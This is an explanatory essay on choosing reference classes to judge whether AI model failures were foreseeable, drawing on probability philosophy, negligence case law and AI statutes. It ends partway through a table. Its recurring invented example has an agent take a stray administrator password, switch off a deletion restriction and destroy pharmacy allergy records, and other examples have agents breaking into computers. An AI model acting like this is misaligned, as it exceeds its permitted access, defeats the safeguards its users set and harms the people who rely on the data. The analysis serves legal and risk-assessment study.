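# Choosing reference classes to judge whether an AI model's failure was foreseeable

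## What it means to call a model failure foreseeable

An AI model's failure is foreseeable if a particular forecaster, with the information available on a particular date, should have considered it a real possibility. The failure might be a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) deleting a customer's files. Nobody yet understands these models well enough to predict all their failures from their design. Forecasters mostly look at what earlier models did, so their conclusions depend on which models they choose.

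A reference class is the set of earlier cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If the class is 1,000 earlier test runs, and agents deleted files in 20 of them, the base rate of file deletion is 2 percent.

### One man, several death rates

The reference class problem arises when one case belongs to many classes with different rates, and nothing obvious settles which rate applies to it. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated it with John Smith, a thirty-year-old man with cancer who lives in India. In Venn's made-up figures, 2 percent of thirty-year-old men die within a year, compared with 10 percent of residents of India and 80 percent of men with cancer. All three rates may be accurate, and Smith belongs to all three groups, so his chance of dying within the year could be put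 at 2, 10 or 80 percent, depending on the group chosen.

The problem is mild when one class contains the other, as the class of all men contains the class of thirty-year-old men. Widening the class brings in members who resemble Smith less, while narrowing it eventually leaves too few members for the rate to mean much. Venn advised widening the class only as long as the gain in numbers outweighs the loss in resemblance.

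Choosing a reference class is harder when the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked what to tell an English person with tuberculosis. If English people with tuberculosis are a small part of both groups, nearly all of them could die in Madeira, or nearly all could recover there, and both figures would still be true. A doctor would probably guess that having tuberculosis matters more than being English, but would be relying on medical knowledge rather than the two figures.

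Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who worked on the problem in the 1930s, advised using "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". For a man of forty with tuberculosis, that means men of forty with tuberculosis, rather than everyone of forty or everyone with tuberculosis. Reichenbach's reason was that narrower classes produce more correct predictions. Suppose an event happens in half the cases in a class. Someone who always bets on the event wins 50 percent of the bets. If the class can be split into two equal parts, one where the event happens a quarter of the time and one where it happens three quarters of the time, that person can bet against the event in the first part and on it in the second, and win 75 percent. A split that leaves the rate unchanged doesn't improve the predictions, which is why a doctor can ignore the first letter of the patient's name.

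The rule is a natural place to start, although it doesn't settle the Madeira case, where neither class is narrower than the other, and philosophers have other objections to it. It matters for foreseeability because it makes the right probability depend on what the forecaster knew as well as on the case. A doctor who has taken an X-ray can place the patient in a narrower class than a doctor who has not, so the two should give different probabilities for the same patient, and neither is making a mistake.

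A new AI model is in Smith's position. Suppose a developer is about to release an agent with internet access and wants to know how likely it is to break into a stranger's computer during a task. The developer's own earlier agents did this in 1 run out of 10,000, while agents from all companies with comparable hacking skill did it in 1 run out of 200. The new agent belongs to both classes. Over a million runs, the first rate implies about 100 break-ins and the second about 5,000. These numbers are invented, but a difference like this can determine whether people later call a failure foreseeable.

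### Three claims in one word

Calling a model failure foreseeable can mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the failure was possible in principle, that it had a non-negligible probability given the evidence at the time, or that someone should have acted on that probability.

A general-purpose model could in principle do almost anything its tools permit. For example, an agent that can write code and reach the internet could attack a hospital, and no data is needed to establish that. A developer who had to guard against every possible failure could not release anything, so a finding that a failure was merely possible is of little use to a court or a regulator.

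A claim about how probable a failure was needs a reference class, a date, and a rough scale of use. The date matters because the record of earlier models grows every month. Scale matters because a failure that occurs in 1 run out of 100,000 is negligible for a person who uses the model once, but a company that handles a million runs a day would see about ten a day. The claim can be true even if nobody calculated the probability at the time. However, a failure's occurrence does not prove that it was probable.

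Whether someone ought to have acted is partly a moral or legal question, so a base rate alone isn't enough to answer it. The answer also depends on how bad the failure would be, how burdensome the available precautions would be, and who was in a position to take them. A 1 percent chance that a chatbot recommends a fatal dose is a reason not to release it, while the same chance that it misspells a customer's name calls for very little precaution.

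Many disputes about foreseeability arise because people offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. A critic who finds an old speculative essay describing the failure has shown that it was possible, and perhaps that some people took it seriously, but not that the developer should have acted. A developer who replies that no model had ever followed this exact chain of steps has shown, at most, that the failure was improbable when described in great detail. The broader kind of failure may have been common. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a study of how US negligence law should treat AI agents, Abungu (2026) expects plaintiffs to frame the risk in general terms and defendants to point to the particular chain of events.

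### Who makes the judgment, and when

Before a model is released, developers and outside evaluators have to judge which of its many possible failures are foreseeable, while the outcome is still open. Europe has a written procedure for this. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) ask companies that sign up to carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. The companies have to list the risks that could stem from the model, taking into account information about "similar models" and about serious incidents and near misses. They also have to gather evidence that does not depend on the model itself, for instance by reviewing databases of past incidents. This is reasoning from a reference class, though the Code does not call it that, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which models count as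 similar.

Courts, regulators and incident investigators judge whether a failure was foreseeable after it has happened. They start from one known failure and have to reconstruct what a forecaster could have known earlier. The *Code of Practice* warns that the information leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and that some of it may be lost or overwritten by the time the company learns of the incident. Its remedy is for companies to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong.

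Insurers make this judgment when they set a price, and it is easier for them in one respect because they can rely on the long run, while a court deciding a single case cannot. Venn pointed out that an insurance office could charge a consumptive Englishman either the English rate or the consumptive rate and come out right in the long run, because each table already averages over people like him. This stops working once consumptives learn which rate is lower and all ask for it. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, similarly distinguish estimating the probability for one individual from making predictions about many. They argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer with thousands of AI policies may be able to use a reference class that would be hard to defend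 in a trial about one of them, but an insurer with a handful of policies on very similar models is closer to the court's position.

### The word in law

The EU's AI Act uses foreseeability in defining systemic risk, a category that brings extra duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society as a whole, fundamental rights, or public health, safety and security. The wording is the same in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which includes the 2026 amendments. *Recital 110* on the same site gives examples of these effects, including major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors.

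The word "foreseeable" extends the definition to harms that have not yet happened. But none of the 68 definitions in the European Commission's text explains "reasonably foreseeable". The closest entry, for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", refers to "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", which leaves the phrase unexplained. The Act does define risk, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This suggests that foreseeability depends on how probable a harm is, not just on whether it is possible, though the definition of risk sets no threshold.

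California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, puts the word into its central definition. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

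- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model, so by then they need a view on what is foreseeable. They may have to judge foreseeability again after a harm occurs. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and one kind of critical safety incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Read literally, that clause applies only if the risk had been foreseeable, so a developer has to decide whether it was. Other clauses would cover some unforeseeable disasters,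 such as a loss of control that kills someone, but apparently not all of them.

Neither statute displaces the older law of negligence, under which an injured person sues someone for carelessness. US state courts divide a negligence claim into five elements and, as Abungu explains, consider foreseeability under three of them:

- Duty: did the defendant owe the injured person reasonable care in the first place?
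- Breach: did the defendant fall short of that care, given how likely and how severe the harm looked and what precautions were available?
- Proximate cause: was the injury close enough in kind to the foreseeable risk for the defendant to be liable for it?

Judges decide duty, and juries usually decide the rest. Breach is closest to the question an evaluator asks before release, because it depends on the risk the conduct created, not the injury that followed. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar W. Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers, judged by what each driver knew or should have known when setting out. Proximate cause also depends on the details of the actual injury, so a claim can fail on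 that element if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events.

Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, while most other states keep it, and many of those examine the particular injury in some detail. Abungu wants the courts that keep it to accept as a general matter that autonomous agents may cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Abungu argues that developers chose designs that perform well but are hard to predict, and should not escape liability by pointing to that unpredictability. The choice may not have been entirely free, since simpler and more transparent designs cannot do the same work. Reference classes would still be needed under this proposal, because it covers only personal injury and, at the duty stage, requires little more than that the injury be possible. Breach and proximate cause would still depend on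 the facts of each case, including the record of earlier models.

### The order of the judgment

The steps are the same before release and after a failure, but anyone following them after a failure has to take more care over the date and the verdict.

1. Describe the failure, and decide how broadly. "An agent broke into another company's systems" and "an agent used this flaw in this program" will have very different records behind them.
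2. Fix the date and the forecaster. A small firm that uses a model does not have the test results that its developer has.
3. Choose the reference class: which earlier models and incidents count as similar, and which rival classes would have given a different rate.
4. Estimate the rate. This takes a count of failures and also a count of the runs, uses or hours in which a failure could have occurred.
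5. Allow for failures that no earlier model has shown. A class with no failures in it does not make the probability zero.
6. Reach a verdict on what was possible, what was probable and what someone should have done about it, using only what the forecaster could have known on the date fixed in step 2.

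## Describing the failure, the date and the forecaster

A forecaster has to describe a failure before looking for similar ones. People can describe the same incident broadly or narrowly, and the breadth of the description, which lawyers call the level of generality, often determines whether the failure looks foreseeable.

### One incident at four levels

Suppose a chain of pharmacies asks an agent to free up space on a full server. A setting prevents the agent from deleting shared files. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old script, uses it to turn the setting off, and deletes a folder named "tmp_old", which holds customers' allergy records. Two days later a pharmacist sees no allergy on the screen and gives penicillin to an allergic customer, who ends up in hospital.

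The table describes this invented incident at four levels, with an equally invented record of earlier cases.

| Description | Earlier cases | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent caused harm. | Very many, of every sort | None in particular |
| 2. The agent destroyed data that its user needed. | Many | Keep backups |
| 3. The agent used a password that nobody had given it to get round a restriction, and then destroyed data that its user needed. | A few | Keep passwords out of the agent's reach |
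| 4. The agent found this password in this script, turned off this setting and deleted "tmp_old", and a pharmacist then gave this customer penicillin. | None | Same as level 3 |

Each description adds detail to the one above it, so the probability can only fall from one row to the next. If agents destroy needed data in 1 out of 1,000 runs, and use a stray password to do it in 1 out of 50 of those, then level 3 happens in 1 out of 50,000 runs. Naming the folder and the drug brings the probability close to zero. The customer's lawyer would start with the description at the top of the table and the developer's lawyer with the one at the bottom, and both descriptions could be accurate.

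Levels 1 and 4 of the table are of little use. Level 1 is true of almost any widely used agent, so it doesn't help distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Level 4 has no precedent, but neither does any other event described in full detail, even a routine car crash if the description includes every scratch.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

Courts in negligence cases usually require that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. The defendant need not have been able to foresee how bad it would be or exactly how it would come about. Much therefore depends on how the court defines the kind of harm.

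The rule comes from the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an Australian appeal better known as *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)*. The charterers of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. Wind and tide carried the oil to a wharf where the owners were repairing another ship with welding equipment. Molten metal ignited cotton waste floating on the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The oil had also clogged the wharf's slipways, the sort of damage one would expect from an oil spill. But the trial judge, who heard evidence from a distinguished scientist, found that the charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

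Under an English rule from 1921, a careless defendant had to pay for every "direct" consequence, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council rejected that rule and held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The charterers could have foreseen the clogged slipways but not the fire, so they did not have to pay for the fire in negligence. The judges insisted on treating each kind of damage separately, and the lost records and the allergic reaction in the pharmacy incident would likewise need separate judgments of foreseeability.

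The result depended on how generally the damage was described. Damage to the wharf from spilled oil was foreseeable, but damage by fire was not, and the judges used the narrower description. Merrills (1973), in *Policy and Remoteness*, suggests that courts tend to think a test is simpler than it is when it easily resolves the case in front of them. The foresight test looked easy in 1961 because the trial judge had already found that nobody could have expected the fire.

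Two years later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to apply the new rule in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone for a tea break, leaving an open manhole under a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle explored the hole with one of the lamps. After they climbed out, the lamp fell in and broke, and the paraffin vapour exploded, sending flames about thirty feet into the air. The younger boy fell into the hole and was badly burned.

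The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, so the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim. The House of Lords unanimously reversed them. A child playing with a paraffin lamp might well get burned, and the judges thought burning and exploding paraffin too similar to count as different kinds of accident. Lord Jenkins pointed out that, under the narrower view, a boy could recover damages if he tipped a lamp over his clothes and set them alight, but not if the lamp exploded in his face. Lord Reid's reason was that the lamp was "a known source of danger" and had merely behaved unpredictably.

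The Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) nine months later. A factory hardened metal parts in a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Someone accidentally knocked the bath's loose asbestos cement cover into the liquid. Nobody was alarmed, and two men went closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. The heat had caused a chemical change in the cover, releasing water that turned to steam. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over twenty years without anyone suspecting that this could happen.

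The Court of Appeal overturned the trial judge's award of £150. Doughty's lawyer had relied on *Hughes*, arguing that everyone knew an object falling into the bath might splash someone with molten liquid, and that the eruption was just a more dramatic splash. Lord Pearce called the comparison "quite unrealistic", and Lord Justice Harman thought the damage was of an entirely different kind.

It is hard to see why the courts decided *Hughes* and *Doughty* differently. In both, something that everyone knew could burn people did so in a way that nobody expected. If an exploding lamp is a variant of a spilling lamp, an erupting bath looks like a variant of a splashing one. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, called the explosion in *Hughes* "but a variant of the foreseeable". In *Doughty*, he stressed that nobody had known the covers were dangerous, but nobody had expected the paraffin vapour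 to explode in *Hughes* either.

*A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness*, a 1965 note in the *Sydney Law Review*, attributes part of the trouble to ambiguity about whether the "kind" that has to be foreseeable is the kind of injury or the kind of accident. Doughty's burns were a foreseeable kind of injury, so Lord Pearce and Lord Justice Harman must have required a foreseeable kind of accident as well. The note prefers the reasoning of the third judge, Lord Justice Diplock, who asked what the employer had done wrong. The only foreseeable danger was a splash, so the employer only had to avoid causing a harmful one. The cover slid in from a few inches up, and no splash touched Doughty. The employer had therefore not been careless about the one risk it could have known of, while the Post Office had been careless about the risk of burns.

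In a later English case, two courts reached opposite results by describing the same accident at different levels of generality. The Law Gazette's *Tort* reported that a council left an abandoned boat beside a block of flats for over two years. Two boys, aged 13 and 14, propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on one of them, severely injuring his spine. The appeal judges in *Regina v London Borough of Sutton, ex parte Jolley* held in 1998 that nobody could reasonably have foreseen an accident from boys working under a propped-up boat. The House of Lords reversed that decision in 2000. According to e-lawresources' *Jolley v Sutton*, the Lords described the risk more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and getting physically hurt in some way. The boy won because his injury fit that description.

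### Foreseeability by category

These cases are likely to matter for AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and technology, sees no conceptual obstacle to applying ordinary negligence principles to harm from AI. The group does expect the results to depend heavily on the facts.

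Some scholars want courts to describe AI failures broadly. Lior, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2024), argues that alignment failures, in which an AI system acts against its makers' or users' intentions, are foreseeable in general but very hard to predict individually. If courts required the specific failure to be foreseeable, companies could cite the difficulty of the alignment problem every time something went wrong. Lior concludes that only a broad description gives companies the right incentives.

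Abungu reaches a similar position by arguing that developers choose to build agents that are hard to predict. Engineers routinely specify a component's inputs and outputs and leave other questions aside. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies that it takes beans and water and makes coffee, but not where the beans come from. Abungu calls these decisions abstraction choices. A developer who trains an agent by rewarding success also makes an abstraction choice, by defining success but leaving the agent to work out how to achieve it.

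Abungu argues that courts have often found an industry's customs careless, so building models like this isn't reasonable just because the whole industry does it. A better defense is that some unpredictability would remain whatever the developer chose. Abungu concedes that this has some merit, but maintains that developers could reduce the unpredictability considerably.

Abungu would use broad categories only at the duty stage. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. Courts in states such as New York look closely at the facts before recognising a duty. In those states, the developer could argue that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent and the hospital's data, and might win before a jury heard the case. Under Abungu's broad category of misuse, misalignment and malfunction, the case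 would reach the jury, which would consider questions such as how carefully the developer tested the agent, whether the hospital used it properly, and whether this particular harm was foreseeable.

Two other legal scholars, Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, also favour categories, though in Abungu's account they use them differently. Weil would relax the test at the proximate cause stage, so that a developer would be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Herbosch argues more generally that negligence law needs only targeted changes, because it can still impose liability when a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

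The difference between Abungu's and Weil's approaches could decide the pharmacy customer's case. Under Abungu's proposal, the customer would easily establish a duty, but a jury might still find the chain of events from a full server to an allergic reaction too unexpected. Weil's approach would make that finding less likely. Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the pharmacy's own claim for its lost data.

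### How broad is too broad

One objection is that everything becomes foreseeable if the category is broad enough. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly every way an agent could hurt someone, so Abungu's category rules out very little. Abungu can accept this because a duty alone does not make anyone liable. The objection is more serious for Weil, who would use broad categories when the court decides how far liability extends. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer was careless, but if the court described the risk just as broadly when judging carelessness, developers would pay for almost any harm their agents caused.

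Lord Justice Diplock objected to much the same reasoning in *Doughty*. The trial judge had reasoned that because everyone knew some substances explode in molten cyanide, the employer had to take every possible precaution against dropping in anything that could explode, even if it could not have known that the object was dangerous. Diplock replied that this would make the employer liable for any explosion, however careful it had been. It would be a similar mistake to argue that because everyone knows some agents misbehave, developers must prevent every kind of misbehaviour.

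The objection rules out level 1, but it doesn't require us to describe the exact sequence of events. Diplock's approach suggests choosing a level in between by asking what the defendant should have done differently and what risk made that precaution worth taking. A description is too broad if it doesn't point to any particular precaution, and too narrow if it includes details that don't affect the precaution.

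In *Hughes*, one worker staying behind would have kept the boys away from the lamps, protecting them from a spill or an explosion, so the explosion doesn't belong in the description. Removing the boat in *Jolley* would have protected both the children who climbed on it and those who crawled underneath, and the digest *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* records that leaving it had saved the council no money. In *Doughty*, by contrast, a splash would have travelled about a foot, so someone standing two feet away would have been safe from splashes but not from the eruption.

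In the pharmacy incident, the folder's name doesn't affect which precautions would have helped, but the stray password does. The pharmacy could have deleted it from the script, and the developer could have trained the agent to leave such passwords alone. This favours level 3. But level 2 also suggests a sensible precaution, because a backup would have saved the records no matter how the agent came to delete them. When two levels each suggest a useful precaution, an evaluator should judge whether the failure was foreseeable at each level and report any difference. Before release there is no incident to work back from, so the evaluator can start with the precautions that the developer could still take.

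Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, courts should let the case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Breaking into an account with someone else's password might qualify. The plaintiff would no longer need to identify a missed precaution to reach a jury, but the jury would still have to decide whether the developer was at fault.

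### Fixing the date

The same failure can be unforeseeable one year and foreseeable the next. After the accident in *Doughty*, the chemical company ICI, which had installed similar covers, found by experiment that they always caused an eruption in liquid hotter than 500 degrees. Once that result was known, a factory that let a cover slip into its bath would have had a much weaker defence. The Court of Appeal judged Doughty's employer by what people knew at the time of the accident, and the Privy Council likewise warned against hindsight in *The Wagon Mound*.

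An AI failure often has more than one relevant date. One is the date the developer released the model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can also restrict or withdraw it at any time, so it is in effect deciding every day to keep offering it. Suppose the developer released the pharmacy's agent in January, another customer reported in February that the agent had used a stray password, and the pharmacy incident happened in March. It would be unfair to criticise the release based on the February report, but the developer has to account for that report when defending its decision to leave the agent unchanged.

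The date a forecaster could have learned of an earlier incident matters more than the date it happened. If an agent misbehaved in December but the company involved told nobody until April, an outside forecaster in March could not have used the incident as evidence, though the company could have.

### Fixing the forecaster

US juries judge a defendant by what it actually knew or should have known at the time, as Abungu explains. For an AI developer, this brings in evidence from several places:

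- What the developer knew. This includes its test results, users' complaints and warnings from staff, many of which outsiders never see.
- What a reasonable developer would have known. This includes the results of tests that the developer should have run but didn't. Otherwise a developer could make failures unforeseeable by not looking for them.
- What the public record held, such as published evaluations, research papers and incident databases. Outsiders can check it most easily, and a large developer would struggle to explain why it hadn't read the important parts.

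Another choice is how expert the forecaster should be. One criticism of *The Wagon Mound* that Merrills reports is that the judges treated an expert witness's knowledge as if an ordinary reasonable person would have had it. A leading AI developer can fairly be held to the standard of AI experts because it employs them, but a pharmacy can't.

A forecaster's own experience can also mislead. In *Hughes*, the Post Office argued that its workers could not have expected children, because the road was quiet, the nearest house was 400 yards away, and no children had bothered them that week. Lord Guest noticed that the workers' experience covered only the previous five days, while the accident happened on a Saturday. The manhole's location in a public street in the middle of a city was more relevant. A developer that has tested an agent only on tidy practice servers has similarly limited experience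 for predicting what the agent will do on a customer's real server.

Sometimes no single party has all the evidence. In the pharmacy incident, the developer might have known that its agents sometimes use stray passwords but not that this server held allergy records, while the pharmacy knew about the records but perhaps not about this behavior. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) proposes judging each party by whether it behaved responsibly given what it knew of the system's tendencies. Whether the failure was foreseeable therefore needs a separate answer for the developer and for the pharmacy.

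### A template for the question

Once these choices are made, the question becomes: "Given [evidence], should [forecaster] have considered [failure] a real possibility on [date]?" The table shows the completed questions for the developer and the pharmacy.

| | Developer | Pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The agent uses a password it comes across to get round a restriction, and destroys data that its user needs | The agent destroys customers' medical records, and a customer receives the wrong treatment |
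| Date | The January day on which it released the agent | The March day on which it gave the agent access to the server |
| Forecaster | A reasonable developer of agents, with this developer's own records | A reasonable pharmacy business with no special knowledge of AI |
| Evidence to include | Its own test results, results of tests it should have run, and published incidents up to January | The developer's published warnings, and what the pharmacy knew or should have known about its own server |
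| Evidence to leave out | The February report and the incident itself | The incident itself, and any test results the developer kept private |

The developer needs a second copy of the form, one that includes the February report, for its decision to leave the agent unchanged in March. The words "real possibility" are deliberately vague because English judges have declined to tie foreseeability to a fixed probability. Anyone who fills in the form before release should keep it as a record of what the forecaster knew and which failures they had in mind.

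## Rules philosophers have proposed for choosing a reference class

Once the failure, the date and the forecaster are fixed, the forecaster has to decide which earlier cases to count. Philosophers have proposed several rules for this. We can test them on the new agent described earlier, whose break-in rate could be 1 in 10,000, going by its developer's record, or 1 in 200, going by its hacking skill. Each rule excludes some bad choices, but none can be relied on to settle which rate to use.

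### The narrowest class

Most philosophers still start from Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* describes several problems with this rule. One is that the narrowest class contains only the case itself. Thorn's example is Flint, a neighbor's dachshund. In the class that contains only Flint, the share of dogs with fleas is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which without examining the dog. The requirement of "reliable statistics" is meant to exclude such classes, but it doesn't specify how much data is enough.

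The rule also allows absurd classes. Suppose we want to know whether Flint will live to twelve, and we put him in a class with every dachshund that died before that age. This class is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and almost none of its members reached twelve, but that gives us no reason to expect Flint to die young. A developer could similarly put its new agent in a class with every earlier agent that never broke into anything. Philosophers agree that such classes should not count, but according to Thorn, they have mostly excluded them by appealing to "projectability", the idea that only some descriptions support predictions, without explaining which descriptions do.

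Two sensible classes can conflict even when neither is narrower than the other, as in Venn's Madeira example. In the 1950s, the philosopher Stephen Barker gave a version about a Texan philosopher. If nearly all Texans are rich and hardly any philosophers are, the two classes give opposite answers about whether this person is likely to be rich.

When a case belongs to two reference classes, there are sometimes data on their overlap. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* gives the example of Jones, who is between fifty and sixty years old and also between fifty-five and sixty-five. The two age groups have different chances of living another fifteen years. Together, the two facts put Jones between fifty-five and sixty, and a life table will have a rate for that group. For the new agent, as for the Texan philosopher, there may be no data on the overlap, because its developer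 may never have built such a skilled agent before. Reichenbach advised making no judgment in such cases until there are more data on the overlap. An evaluator can sometimes collect them by testing the new agent, but a court has to decide with the data it has.

### Kyburg's intervals

From 1961 onwards, the philosopher Henry Kyburg developed a more exact version of the narrowest-class rule. Kyburg gave each class a range of possible rates instead of a single rate, so that a forecaster could tell a class that disagrees with another from one that is merely less informative. Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, wrote a program to apply Kyburg's rules and illustrated them with the chance that the New York Mets would win their next baseball game. Three situations can arise:

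- The Mets win 30 to 50 percent of home games. For home games in which Dwight Gooden pitches and Keith Hernandez bats, the rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The second range contains the first, so the classes don't disagree, and the forecaster uses the rate for all home games.
- The rate is 40 to 80 percent for home games and 10 to 60 percent for the narrower class. Neither range contains the other, which Kyburg counts as a disagreement, so the narrower class wins.
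- The rate is 40 to 80 percent for home games and 30 to 70 percent for games in which Hernandez bats. The ranges disagree and neither class contains the other, so the forecaster can use neither and has to look for another class.

This means the class of one, whose range of 0 to 100 percent contains every other range, never displaces a class with real data.

Applied to AI, the rule has the awkward consequence that a developer with a good record can gain from testing lightly, because a few tests are unlikely to displace that record. Suppose the developer tests its new agent 100 times and sees no break-ins. That result is compatible with any rate from zero to about 3 percent. That range includes the older agents' rate of 1 in 10,000, so the developer should keep using the older rate. If the new agent had broken in once during those tests, the range would be about 0.03 to 5 percent, which excludes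 1 in 10,000, and the developer should use the test results instead. Thorn also finds Kyburg's condition too permissive, because it sometimes keeps a broad class in use when a narrower one should have replaced it.

The agent's two original rates disagree and neither class contains the other, so Kyburg's rules discard both. Thorn thinks a forecaster can still give a range in such a case. If 60 percent of small dogs and 40 percent of boarhounds live to twelve, and a dachshund is both, it seems reasonable to put Flint's chance between 40 and 60 percent. The same reasoning puts the new agent's chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200. This range is wide, and the correct figure could still fall outside it, because the rate in the overlap of two classes can be far from the rate in either, as Venn's Madeira example showed.

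Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, goes further and proposes a single number. Form every possible pair with one member from each class, and keep only the pairs in which both members have the outcome or neither does. If the rates in the two classes are r₁ and r₂, the share of the remaining pairs that have the outcome is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

In Thorn's example, Robert lives in an apartment building where 60 percent of residents with south-facing apartments own cars, as do 40 percent of residents on the third floor. Robert belongs to both groups, and the formula gives him a 50 percent chance of owning a car, which seems fair.

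For the new agent, however, the formula gives about 1 in 2 million, far lower than either rate that went into it. This happens because the formula treats 50 percent as neutral. Any rate below 50 percent counts as evidence against a break-in, and two such rates reinforce each other. But a rate of 1 in 200 should count as evidence for a break-in if most agents break in less often. If agents overall break in during 1 run out of 1,000, the developer's rate is a tenth of the average and the rate for highly skilled agents is five times the average. Combining the two comparisons gives about 1 in 2,000. Even this assumes that the developer's methods reduce break-ins by the same factor however skilled the agent is. Loui, whose program used the same formula as Thorn, acknowledged that it involves "a kind of independence assumption". With rare failures, a forecaster who can't test that assumption would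 do better to report the range.

### Homogeneous classes

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no statistically relevant feature divides it further. A feature is statistically relevant if the outcome occurs at a different rate among cases that have it than in the class as a whole. Forecasters split the class whenever they find a relevant feature and otherwise keep the cases together, which preserves as much data as possible.

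Suppose agents with comparable hacking skill have completed 200,000 runs and broken in 1,000 times, a rate of 1 in 200. Half of the runs had open internet access, and 990 of the break-ins happened in that half, so the class isn't homogeneous. The new agent will have internet access, so its rate should be about 1 in 100. Now suppose that splitting the runs with internet access by developer makes no difference. Then it doesn't matter who built the agent, and the developer can't use its own rate of 1 in 10,000, which probably reflects the weaker agents it used to build. With enough data, Salmon's rule could settle the conflict between the two classes.

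Roth and Tolbert point out that no finite amount of data or computation can confirm that a class is homogeneous, because every possible way of dividing it would have to leave the rate unchanged. Rare failures make this problem worse. If a class contains only one failure, any split puts that failure in one part and none in the other, so every feature appears relevant, even the day of the week. A forecaster therefore needs a statistical criterion for ignoring such splits.

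The forecaster must also be able to observe the features without knowing the outcome. Otherwise one could divide the runs into those that ended in a break-in and those that didn't. Both parts would be homogeneous, with break-in rates of 1 and 0, but nobody could tell in advance which part the next run belonged to.

### Causes and symptoms

Another proposal is to define classes only by features that are causally relevant to the outcome. This excludes the day of the week and the class made up of Flint and the short-lived dachshunds. It also avoids relying on coincidental correlations that won't last. Suppose a developer's odd-numbered versions break into computers more often than its even-numbered ones because they happened to get more training in hacking. The version number will predict break-ins only until the developer changes which versions get that training, but the training itself will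 probably continue to matter.

But the proposal excludes too much if taken strictly. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so race was statistically relevant to who worked there. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and she should have looked for one. Attendants wear uniforms because they have the job, so a rule that allowed only causes of having the job would exclude the best evidence available.

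The same is true of an agent that tries forbidden passwords during testing. Those attempts won't cause a later break-in, but they may come from the same tendency, so an evaluator shouldn't ignore them. A better version of the rule would require a causal explanation of why the feature and the failure occur together, whether the feature causes the failure, results from it, or is a symptom of something else. Few well-supported explanations of this kind exist for AI models. Roth and Tolbert add that any theory of the causes has to be tested against data, and several theories may fit the data equally well.

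### Hájek's argument

So far, a probability has meant the rate in some class. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem of choosing a class remains under other accounts of what a probability is. Each of the five main accounts has a version in which the forecaster still faces a choice much like the choice of a class.

| Account | What a probability is | What the forecaster still has to choose |
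|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | The share of cases in a class that have the outcome | The class |
| Classical | The share of equally possible results that include the outcome | How to divide up the possibilities. "Break-in or no break-in" gives 1/2, but "break-in, failed attempt or no attempt" gives 1/3 |
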